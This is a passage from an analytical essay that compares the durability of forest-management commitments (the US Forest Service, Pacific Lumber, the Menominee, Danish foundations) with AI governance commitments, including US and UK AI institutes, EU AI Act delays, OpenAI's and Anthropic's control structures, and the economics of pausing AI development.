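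The new act was much more detailed. It required the service to have a plan for each national forest and to revise it at least every 15 years with help from the public and several kinds of specialist. Each plan had to state how much timber loggers could remove each year without reducing future yields. But the act let planners use more intensive management to justify a larger harvest, the allowable cut effect that had already caused trouble.

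According to *Conservation on the Cusp* (Ruth, 1999), the service's leaders did not believe the act required a substantial change in how they balanced logging and conservation. The timber harvest fell in the years after the act passed, but probably because of the recessions in 1980 and 1982 and because loggers had already taken much of the best timber, not because of the act. When housebuilding recovered, the harvest rose to a record high.

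### The spotted owl

The 1976 act called for plans that preserved a diversity of plants and animals, a provision that later mattered far more than the service expected. Regulations from 1982 required the service to maintain viable populations of the vertebrates in its forests. The northern spotted owl lives mainly in old forest in the Pacific Northwest. In the 1980s biologists estimated that it needed at least 1,000 nesting pairs to survive, which could mean protecting millions of hectares.

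The service's own scientists had done much of the research on old forests, and eight of them had published a summary in 1981. Environmental groups used this kind of work in court. Several laws of the 1970s let citizens sue agencies that failed to enforce those laws, so they did not need the service's permission or the support of the government in power to sue.

William Dwyer, a federal judge in Seattle, first blocked timber sales in the owl's range in March 1989. Congress then passed a temporary measure that let many sales go ahead. In May 1991 Dwyer stopped new sales in the owl's habitat until the service adopted a lawful plan to protect the owl. He found "a deliberate and systematic refusal" to follow the wildlife laws, and blamed senior officials in the executive branch rather than the foresters and scientists under them.

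This failure differed from the shift in the meaning of sustained yield. Officials could reasonably argue about what that term required, but Dwyer found that they had broken the rules on wildlife. The 1976 act finally restrained the service 15 years after Congress passed it, because a court could compare the service's conduct with a specific duty and stop the sales.

President Clinton held a conference on the dispute in Portland, Oregon, in April 1993, and then had a team of scientists draw up what became the Northwest Forest Plan. The plan covered 9.9 million hectares of federal land. Only 16% of that land was available for sustained timber harvesting, with perhaps another 6% in areas set aside for management experiments. Dwyer lifted the injunction in June 1994 and upheld the plan that December.

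Protecting the owl was only one cause of the decline. The Congressional Research Service also lists weaker demand, unstable prices, more lawsuits, new priorities among managers, and poorer timber after decades of heavy cutting. It considers it unsettled how much each factor contributed. But the injunction halted new sales across a region that had supplied much of the timber, and the plan kept most of that land out of regular harvesting.

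The timber harvest also fell without a repeal. Roger Sedjo, an economist writing in Resources, notes that neither new legislation nor a change of party in power caused the decline. By the early 1990s the Forest Service had decided that it had misread its duties towards wildlife, and had begun to call its approach "ecosystem management". Jack Ward Thomas, who became its head in 1993, repeatedly asked leaders in Congress whether they wanted the forests managed mainly for biodiversity, but they never gave a clear answer. GAO, Congress's auditor, still describes the service's mission as providing "sustained yields of various resources, including timber".

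### The case for the service

The service's defenders can say that it gave the public what it wanted. Millions of soldiers came home from the Second World War and started families, and the number of American households rose from 35 million in 1940 to more than 63 million in 1970. Yearly use of lumber and plywood rose from 32 billion board feet in 1945 to 50 billion in 1970. By the 1970s the national forests supplied over 30% of the softwood logs that mills sawed for housing. This also reduced the demand for timber from private land, which gave young pines in the South about 20 years to grow.

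Cutting less also hurt the mill towns, which had grown up partly because the service promised them timber. Tens of thousands of jobs depended on that timber. Protecting the owl kept one promise of the 1976 act but broke the service's older promise to the towns. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Timber Harvests* (1998) concluded that the decline's national effects were fairly modest but that its local effects could be substantial.

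Elected governments are also entitled to change policy. The Reagan and first Bush administrations resisted reducing the timber harvest, as did the committees that set the Forest Service's budget. They had won their elections, and the foresters of 1905 had no right to decide how many houses Americans should build in 1955. A commitment that no later government could alter would be undemocratic, and probably dangerous if it was mistaken.

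This is a good defence of the larger cut, but a weaker defence of how it came about. A lawful change of policy has a date and someone in office who must take responsibility for it, so voters can decide whether they like it. Congress voted openly for timber money every year, but it did not vote clearly on whether to replace most of the remaining old forest with plantations. People who read that their forests were under sustained yield could easily have assumed that the old trees were safe.

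Policy changes announced openly can take a long time to have any effect. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to revive logging on the national forests, but the forests yielded slightly less timber in the year to September 2025 than in the year before. He had been president for only three quarters of that year, which left little time to prepare new sales. The Forest Service had also fallen short before then. Between 2014 and 2023 it sold about 3.0 billion board feet a year against an average target of about 3.3 billion, according to GAO.

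### Abolishing an agency openly

New Zealand changed its forest policy openly. Its Forest Service had grown timber in plantations and looked after much of the country's native forest. In 1987 the Labour government dissolved it. A state-owned corporation took over the commercial plantations, a new Department of Conservation took over most of the native forest, and a small ministry kept the policy work.

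The reform put many people in forestry towns out of work. But each of the new bodies had a narrower purpose, and the public could tell which one to blame if native trees were cut down or the plantations lost money. Voters also had a chance to respond five months later, when they re-elected the government, though for many reasons besides forests.

The American service kept its name, uniform and founding law while its policy changed, and opponents needed years of lawsuits to establish what the new policy was. An agency that survives can therefore mislead people more than one that closes. Closing it is not always better, though, because foresters who stay in their jobs keep their records and skills, and a later government can put them to work on a different policy.

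### Three names for one AI institute

The American government has used both methods on AI, first an open repeal and then quieter changes. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was lawful, and he had campaigned on it. Executive orders are also among the easiest rules to repeal, since a new president can revoke one with a signature.

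The US AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department that tests models, continued after the order ended. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It remained the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and kept studying the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. The department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to oppose burdensome regulation of American companies abroad. Much of the technical work continued under the new name, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published that September.

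The second renaming meant even less by itself. Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His preferred term is "super intelligence". *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department changed its emails, speeches and job titles to match but left legal language alone. The testing body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

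More importantly, the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries an Associated Press investigation. The centre may still be testing as many models as before, but outsiders can no longer see the results. The Forest Service would have done something similar if it had kept its plans but withheld its inventories.

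The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

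The centre still belongs to the Commerce Department on paper, but the White House may now direct some of its work. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked people at the centre to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays The Information's report of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director. This evidence comes from unnamed sources.

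Supporters of the move reasonably argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Without published reports, outsiders could not tell which side was right.

Meanwhile the administration has been open about its general approach. When it announced a safety accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised its preference for working with them over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, is to put the accord into practice with six leading developers. It may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White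 House AI task force*). Voters can judge that policy, but they will find it harder to judge the results because the administration has not said how it will check whether companies keep to the accord. The Biden White House left the same gap in 2023.

In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to abolish, but the history of the 1960 forest act suggests that it would do little else unless the law also included specific duties, such as publishing test results by a fixed date.

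### Britain's narrower institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its own. The government announced that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and a new team would study how criminals use AI.

The change was a real loss for people who had wanted a public body to test models for discrimination. But ministers announced it and gave their reasons, so it was a lawful change of policy, and the institute's work on dangerous capabilities continued. In December 2025 the institute published a report on trends in the more than 30 models it had tested. Its larger budget and published research suggest that it retreated less from safety than the American institute did, although its name alone suggests a similar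 retreat.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six ways of governing AI on qualities such as legitimacy and resilience, where a resilient arrangement has backups and does not depend on any single part. Resilience seemed to depend more than legitimacy did on how well people had designed an institution. Rost did all the ratings alone and presents this pattern as a hypothesis. Still, the American centre looks fragile by this definition of resilience, because it has a small budget and no permanent head, and the executive can change its name and duties without a vote in Congress.

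### Europe's later deadlines

The European Union has kept its AI Act but moved some of its start dates. The act's strictest rules for businesses cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Their makers must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

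In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards explaining how companies could comply were late. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 that the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those in products. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, had already begun in August 2025.

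The legislature made this change openly too, and set new dates that anyone can look up. The reason for the delay is sensible, since companies can hardly follow standards that do not exist. But the original timetable depended on other organisations finishing their work on time, and when they did not, the duties were postponed. If the standards are late again, the same argument could be used to justify another delay in 2027, much as a forester can restart the adjustment period at every revision.

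A postponement can also have permanent effects. Under the act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is mostly exempt from them, unless its maker significantly changes the design or public authorities use it. A company that starts selling a hiring system to private employers in the summer of 2027 may therefore never have to comply, even if the EU keeps to its new date.

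## Can the form of ownership shield a commitment from commercial pressure?

A private company's policy can end when somebody buys the company, without the public vote that European legislators needed to postpone the AI Act. The Pacific Lumber Company had logged the redwoods of northern California with unusual restraint for about fifty years when a financier bought it with borrowed money in 1985 and 1986.

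### Restraint without control

The Murphy family ran Pacific Lumber from Scotia, a town the company owned. Albert Stanwood Murphy, who inherited the business in 1931, had loggers cut selected trees instead of clear-cutting, and limited the logging of old growth to 70% of the inventory. These details come from the IWW, a radical union that considered the Murphys anti-union and so had little reason to flatter them.

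Low costs made it easy for the company to limit its cutting. Warren Murphy, a later member of the family, told the North Coast Journal that manufacturing costs were perhaps 20%, against 60 or 70% at other companies, and that "because of that advantage we could really be the darlings". A company with thinner margins might have started cutting faster decades earlier.

The family managed the company but did not own enough of it to stop a sale. In October 1985 Charles Hurwitz, a Texas financier, offered the shareholders $38.50 a share, or nearly $800 million. His company, Maxxam, was already the largest known shareholder with only 4.6% of the stock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maxxam’s $800-Million Offer Termed ‘Inadequate’*. The board rejected the offer and adopted some takeover defences, but gave in when Hurwitz raised his offer.

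### Why uncut trees attract buyers

The trees the Murphys had left standing were a large part of what made the company worth buying. The normal forest from the earlier examples, which holds 200,000 m³ of wood and has a yearly cut of 5,000 m³, shows why. Investors who want a 5% return and expect the owner to keep cutting at that rate forever will value the forest at the price of 100,000 m³ of wood (5,000/0.05). A bidder can offer them a fifth more, the price of 120,000 m³. The bidder can then fell the trees over 40 years old, which hold 150,000 m³, repay the purchase price with 30,000 m³ to spare, and still own the land and the young trees.

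Interest gives the bidder a reason to sell the timber quickly. At 5%, selling the older trees in equal amounts over five years is worth about 130,000 m³ today. Selling them over ten years is worth about 116,000 m³, which no longer covers the price. An owner who cuts cautiously leaves more standing timber that a buyer could sell to pay for a takeover, so keeping the commitment can give somebody a motive to buy the company and end the commitment.

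Pacific Lumber's shareholders may not have known how much timber they owned. Steffy writes in *It seems like Charles Hurwitz just can't catch a break* that the old managers had not accurately inventoried the timber for more than 30 years, and that the share price had languished. The column is sympathetic to Hurwitz and appears on his own website, but its account fits what happened. A better inventory might have forced Hurwitz to pay more, but it would not have stopped shareholders from selling.

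### Twenty years of debt

The purchase cost nearly $900 million, most of it borrowed. Hurwitz sold businesses that Pacific Lumber owned, including a welding division and a farming company, and sharply increased the harvest. The first two figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Firm's Plan to Curb Timber Cutting Called 'Fairy Tale'*, and the others from Mintz (2008), in *New Era for Humboldt's Redwoods*.

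| Period | Yearly harvest (million board feet) |
|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 137 |
| After the takeover | 248 |
| 2000–2005 | 150 to 160 |
| 2006 | 99 |
| 2007 | 74 |
| New owner's plan from 2008 | about 55 |

A company executive acknowledged to California legislators that paying off the takeover debt was a primary reason for the increase. Some employees tried to organise their own buyout. Two of them complained that the company had punished them for it, but the National Labor Relations Board ruled that federal labour law did not protect workers who tried to overthrow their company's management (Los Angeles Times, *NLRB Rules in Favor of Pacific Lumber*, 1989).

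Years of protests and lawsuits led to the Headwaters agreement of 1999. The state and federal governments paid $480 million, or about $64,000 an acre, for 7,500 acres of the oldest redwoods, which the Murphys' policy had spared at no public expense. The company agreed to limit logging on its remaining 200,000 acres or so and accepted a plan to protect the habitat of 17 species.

The agreement did not rescue the company. After two decades of heavier logging, the company still owed $750 million in 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Titan of Logging Threatens to Topple* (2005). In January 2007 it could not make a $27 million interest payment and filed for bankruptcy.

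### Was regulation to blame?

Pacific Lumber blamed the state, whose regional water boards had restricted logging further because sediment was washing into streams. The boards had not signed the Headwaters agreement and did not consider themselves bound by it. Hurwitz told Steffy that the restrictions were "a pure breach of contract". The company said it had already spent about $65 million complying with the habitat plan and had increased its scientific staff from eight to 52. A spokesman for the state's water regulator replied that plenty of well-run companies made a profit while obeying similar rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pacific Lumber Co. files for bankruptcy*.

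The restrictions reduced the company's income, but the debt made that loss fatal. If the $27 million in interest fell due twice a year, as is usual for bonds, the company owed about $545 in interest for every thousand board feet it cut in 2006. It reported losing between $28 million and $98 million a year from 1999. If those were losses after interest, as is normal, the company would have made money in its better years without the debt.

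Later events also count against Hurwitz's account. Steffy predicted that no owner could make a profit under the restrictions. In July 2008 a judge transferred the land to the Fisher family, which owns the Gap clothing chain. The new Humboldt Redwood Company chose to cut a quarter less than Pacific Lumber had in its worst year, and it has stayed in business. But it began without most of the old debt, and its owners were rich enough to wait for the trees to grow.

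The new owners promised to end clear-cutting, leave all old growth standing and cut less than the forest grows. Darryl Cherney, who had spent years fighting Maxxam, asked Mintz whether they would keep these promises, which nothing in the sale obliged them to do. The protections that outlasted Pacific Lumber no longer depended on who owned the company. The habitat plan runs for fifty years and passed to the new owners with the land, and the 7,500 acres belong to the public.

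### The Menominee forest

The Menominee, a Native American people in Wisconsin, have logged their forest commercially for about as long as Pacific Lumber existed. Their reservation dates from 1854, when the forest held an estimated 1.2 billion board feet of timber. They have since cut more than 2 billion, and about 1.7 billion are still standing. The 1854 figure is rough because nobody had surveyed the forest properly, but the tribe has certainly cut far more wood than it started with and still has a large forest.

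The form of ownership was part of the reason. The United States holds the land in trust for the tribe, so members have no shares to sell, and nobody can buy the forest without an act of Congress. A 1908 law also limited the harvest, generally to 20 million board feet a year, and required foresters to select mature trees. Federal officials later clear-cut parts of the forest anyway. The tribe sued and won $8.5 million in 1951. A trustee can also break a commitment, and in this case the people with a long-term interest in the forest enforced it.

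The tribe nearly lost the forest because of the settlement. When it asked Congress to release some of the money to its members, Senator Arthur Watkins insisted that the tribe first accept "termination", the end of its legal status as a tribe. Congress passed the termination law in 1954, and it took full effect in 1961. The forest and sawmill went to a new company, Menominee Enterprises. Members held its shares through a voting trust.

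The amended 1954 law still required sustained yield, and the company did not strip the forest. But it now had to pay property taxes and support a poor new county with hardly any other industry. When money ran short, it joined a developer to create an artificial lake and sell the surrounding lots to outsiders. The sustained-yield rule limited how fast the company could cut trees but did not stop it from selling the land. Tribal members organised against the sales, and in December 1973 Congress restored the tribe and provided for the remaining land to return to federal trust.

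We can't conclude from one forest that tribal ownership works, especially when that forest is famous because it survived. The Menominee also had reasons to protect it that a company lacks, since they live there and can't move the tribe elsewhere. But the years of termination are a useful comparison, because ownership passed to a company while the people and the trees stayed the same. The company began selling land when it needed cash.

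### Companies that foundations own

Few companies can put their assets in federal trust, but a founder can give a company to a foundation. Such foundations are common in Denmark, where they control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk. A foundation has no shareholders. Its board follows a charter and usually chooses its new members, so a bidder cannot win control by offering the company's public shareholders a high price.

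*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. The foundations kept their companies for longer than other owners did, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. People usually quote this research as finding that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

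The gap probably exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded, and a company that fails at the age of five never comes to be owned by one. Suppose an ordinary company has a 10% chance of lasting 40 years, with the same risk of failure every year. Once it has reached 30, its chance of reaching 40 is 56%. If foundations typically received companies at about that age, and the researchers counted survival from the founding, selection alone could produce almost the whole difference. Foundation-owned companies' lower borrowing is more relevant to what happened to Pacific Lumber, but it may also reflect selection, since cautious founders may be more likely to choose foundations.

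A company can survive and still drop its promises, and a foundation can change its rules when it needs money. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter used to require it to hold a majority of the brewery's shares. In 2007 the foundation got permission to reduce its holding to a quarter of the capital, as long as it kept 51% of the votes. This let Carlsberg issue new shares for a large acquisition.

### OpenAI's board and its foundation

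OpenAI began as a charity. When it set up a business in 2019 to raise money, the charity's board kept control of the business, and investors accepted a cap on their profits. According to Time, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this structure. On 17 November 2023 the directors used their power to dismiss him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

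Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at over $80 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had been free to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff and investors.

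The dispute concerned Altman's candour, not a particular safety commitment. Some employees may simply have thought the board had treated him badly, and the board gave little explanation for its actions. Still, directors who tried to enforce a long pause would depend on the same staff and investors.

Investors soon put pressure on the structure. A $40 billion funding round in March 2025 could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had proposed in December 2024 to leave the charity with shares but no control. In May 2025 it dropped the plan to end the charity's control, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states.

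The version that OpenAI completed in October 2025 removed the cap on profits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove its directors, so it could sell shares without losing control of the board.

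The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan only after setting conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to halt a model's release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These conditions are more specific than a promise to benefit humanity, and the power to halt a release is close to the power a pause commitment needs. But the committee may decide never to use that power. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and when the restructuring took effect, all of them except Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, which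 is still a small number of people to overrule a company of OpenAI's size.

### Anthropic's shares and its trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it splits control between its founders and a trust. Since its listing, it has had five classes of shares. The terms below come from its prospectus and from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

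| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
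| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Hurwitz could not have taken over a company structured like this. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still lose any vote that the founders opposed, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' vote either. But the founders and the board could still agree to a sale, since a merger generally needs only the board's approval and a majority of the votes.

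Who can amend the arrangement is less clear. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that under the charter in force shortly before the listing, nobody could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. But the trust also has its own agreement. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's rules were still undisclosed in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

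Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside shareholders much better than from the people who run the company. Employees could check the founders by refusing to side with them, but many employees own ordinary shares and would lose money if a safety decision hurt the share price.

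### Who comes next?

The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Trustees serve terms of only one year, and existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Anthropic says trustees have no financial stake in the company. Of the five original trustees from 2023, who included the well-known AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Shah leads a global health organisation, and the other three current members are a national security expert, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership could shift in this way without any change to its formal powers.

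The trust has also been slow to use its main power, which is choosing directors. One of the directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still vacant in October. The vacancy left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties, so for about five months the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to.

Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can direct the group's 50.1% vote, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If a majority cannot agree, that vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special vote ends once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of leaving every year, the vote would have about an even chance of ending within 20 years, less than half the usual rotation of Sitka spruce.

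After that, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* cites a Reuters report for this, and adds that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose even if the wrong people gained control of the trust's share.

Anthropic's stated purpose is too general to settle most decisions about safety. Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 charter committed it to developing AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current wording is "the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors could cite either version to support a pause or a faster release, and the purpose did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its pause commitment. The structure determines who may make such choices. It protects a safety commitment from investors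 only as long as the founders, or the directors whom the trust appoints, want to keep it.

### When the money runs short

Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the offering, which closed on 20 November. The company received nearly all the proceeds, about $92 billion before fees.

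But Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing power. The cash and the new money cover little more than a quarter of that, and the rest has to come from future revenue or new investors. At the third-quarter 2026 rate of $16.8 billion a quarter, the commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue. Anthropic may be able to renegotiate some of these contracts or resell computing power it does not need, which Pacific Lumber could not do with its interest payments. If revenue falls short and Anthropic cannot renegotiate or resell enough, a long pause could leave it unable to pay its suppliers, whoever holds the votes. Hurwitz fully controlled Pacific Lumber and still had to cut enough redwood to pay the bondholders.

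## Can a commitment hold when competitors do not share it?

Pacific Lumber had to keep cutting because of its debts, but an AI developer with no debt can face similar pressure from competitors. If it stops and they carry on, it may lose its lead without making anyone safer. This was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026.

### The argument against stopping alone

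In the rewritten policy, Anthropic argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers' models. It said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

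Suppose two developers, Careful and Rival, each decide whether to pause until their safeguards are ready. The table shows their payoffs, with Careful's first. The numbers are invented, and each combines a developer's profits with its interest in avoiding a disaster.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Careful pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Careful continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rival pauses, Careful gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If Rival continues, Careful gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

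The result depends on two assumptions, that pausing alone is very bad for Careful and that Careful's choice has no effect on Rival's. The first fails if Careful has a large lead, because Rival can't overtake it during a short pause. Pausing alone might then be worth 2 to Careful, more than the 1 it gets from racing. Anthropic accepts this, and its current policy still requires some delays when it is clearly ahead.

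The second assumption fails if Rival might follow Careful's example. If the chance of this is p, pausing is worth 3p to Careful on average, so it beats racing when p is more than one in three. The same calculation applies if a pause might persuade a government to make everyone stop. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. But they had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

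Developers do copy one another. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the ideas behind them later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, a developer gives up far less by publishing a framework than by pausing, so these examples are weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause. Rivals may also copy a retreat. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use its 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own.

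A developer that cares only about total risk needs to know how much of the risk it avoids would come from its rivals instead. Forest economists have tried to measure a very similar effect.

### Where the felling went

In economics, leakage is the share of a harm avoided in one place that reappears elsewhere because others take up the activity. Logging on federal land in the western United States collapsed in the 1990s, which gave economists a large case to study. *Federal timber restrictions, interregional spillovers, and the impact on US softwood markets* (Wear and Murray, 2004) uses a statistical model of the American softwood market to simulate the effect of the cut in federal timber sales. The model includes supply from the Pacific Northwest, the South and Canada, so it can estimate how much more each region would sell as prices rose.

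*Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs* (Murray, McCarl and Lee, 2004) reports that from 1990 to 1995 loggers took an average of 2,067 million board feet a year less from public land in the West, and other owners made up much of the difference.

| Where owners felled more | Extra felling (million board feet a year) | Leakage so far |
|---|---|---|
| Private land in the West | 895 | 43% |
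| The US South | 299 | 58% |
| Canada | 550 | 84% |

The restrictions prevented about 16% of the felling across North America, compared with more than half when only the West is counted. Some of that 16% may have moved overseas, which the model did not cover. Wear and Murray also estimate that the restrictions raised lumber prices by about 15% in the mid-1990s. Lumber buyers lost, while sawmills in the South and Canada gained, as did timber producers in every region. An AI developer's rivals would also profit if it paused, so they would have a reason to praise the pause but not to join it.

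Other estimates of leakage are lower. *A Global Assessment of Regional Forest Carbon Leakage* gives 10 to 61% for the early years of schemes that cover one broad type of forest. California's rules for carbon credits assume 20% when a forest owner reduces felling, according to the *Review of Carbon Implications of Proforestation* (2020) by NCASI, the forest industry's research body. NCASI cites the 84% figure in a paper that criticises proposals to leave forests uncut.

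Murray and colleagues also worked out a formula for leakage:

L = (e × C₁) / ([e − E × (1 + φ)] × C₂).

Here e is the percentage by which other owners increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and E is the matching figure for buyers, which is negative because they buy less. φ is the protected forest's usual supply as a fraction of everyone else's. C₁ is the harm from felling a unit of wood elsewhere, and C₂ is the harm from felling it in the protected forest. Murray and colleagues measured harm as lost carbon.

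With values from Wear and Murray's model (e = 0.46, E = −0.06, φ = 0.045) and equal harm in both places, the formula gives leakage of just under 90%. This is close to the model's own estimate of 84%, but it isn't an independent check because the inputs come from that model. Leakage is so high because buyers hardly reduce their purchases when the price rises. If they responded as strongly as sellers, leakage would be roughly 50%.

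By this formula, a small project has a higher percentage of leakage than a large one, though people sometimes argue that a small project causes little leakage because it barely affects the market. If a small country stops exporting timber, the world price hardly moves, so there may be no extra felling at home, but foreign loggers can easily replace what it used to sell. Leakage is lower if the protected wood has no close substitute.

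The same should be true of AI. If a middling developer pauses, its customers can switch to another model almost at once, whereas if the leader pauses, nobody else can yet supply what it was about to sell. A pause by the leader should therefore achieve more, and the leader also loses less by pausing.

The ratio of C₁ to C₂ matters most for Anthropic's argument. With 84% leakage and equal harm per board foot, restraint still prevents 16% of the harm. It increases total harm only if the replacement felling is at least 19% more harmful per board foot. By the same reasoning, a pause would make the world less safe only if rivals replaced most of what the developer withheld and their models were noticeably more dangerous than its own. Losing the developer's safety research could also make a pause harmful overall. All of this is plausible, but high leakage alone does not establish it.

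The answer also depends on which harm people care about. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, estimated the effects of a reduction in timber from public forests in the western United States and from British Columbia. Added together, its figures imply that loggers elsewhere replaced about 62% of the lost wood but felled 12% more area than the reduction spared. A hectare of public forest on the wet western side held 530 m³ of wood, compared with 183 m³ in Finland.

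Protecting old forests looks much better when measured by carbon. Murray and colleagues used another model, limited to the United States, to test the effect of protecting about 100,000 acres of old growth in the Pacific Northwest. The felling moved to forests that stored less carbon, so it cancelled only 16% of the carbon benefit. None of these figures includes the old forests' value to the animals in them. A spotted owl in Oregon keeps its home even if a pine plantation in Georgia supplies all the missing timber. Similarly, a developer that withholds a model with a dangerous flaw prevents any harm that flaw would have caused, even if its customers buy a different model.

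Leakage is likely to be low if a whole country or sector takes part, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). American lumber companies tried to bind their whole sector during the Depression.

### The Lumber Code

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let each industry draft a code of fair competition. Once the president approved a code, it bound every company in the industry, and companies that followed it were exempt from antitrust law. Franklin Roosevelt signed the lumber industry's code that August. It covered 48 divisions of the industry and provided for production quotas and minimum prices, according to *President Signs Lumber Code*. Article X of the code dealt with conservation.

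The industry and the government worked out the details of Article X at a conference that the lumber manufacturers' association had suggested. Under the rules proposed in early 1934, loggers would generally cut selected trees rather than clear whole stands and, where they could, leave some saleable timber for the next crop. Companies that practised sustained yield would get a 10% larger production quota.

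The larger quota was a clever way to deal with leakage. Normally, a company that cuts less timber loses business to its competitors. Under the code, quotas limited what those competitors could sell, so a careful company could gain business from them.

The industry also protected itself. It noted in the final text, printed in *Forest Practice Rules Added to Lumber Code*, that its success would depend on "the extent and character of public cooperation in each state", so a company that fell short could blame the authorities.

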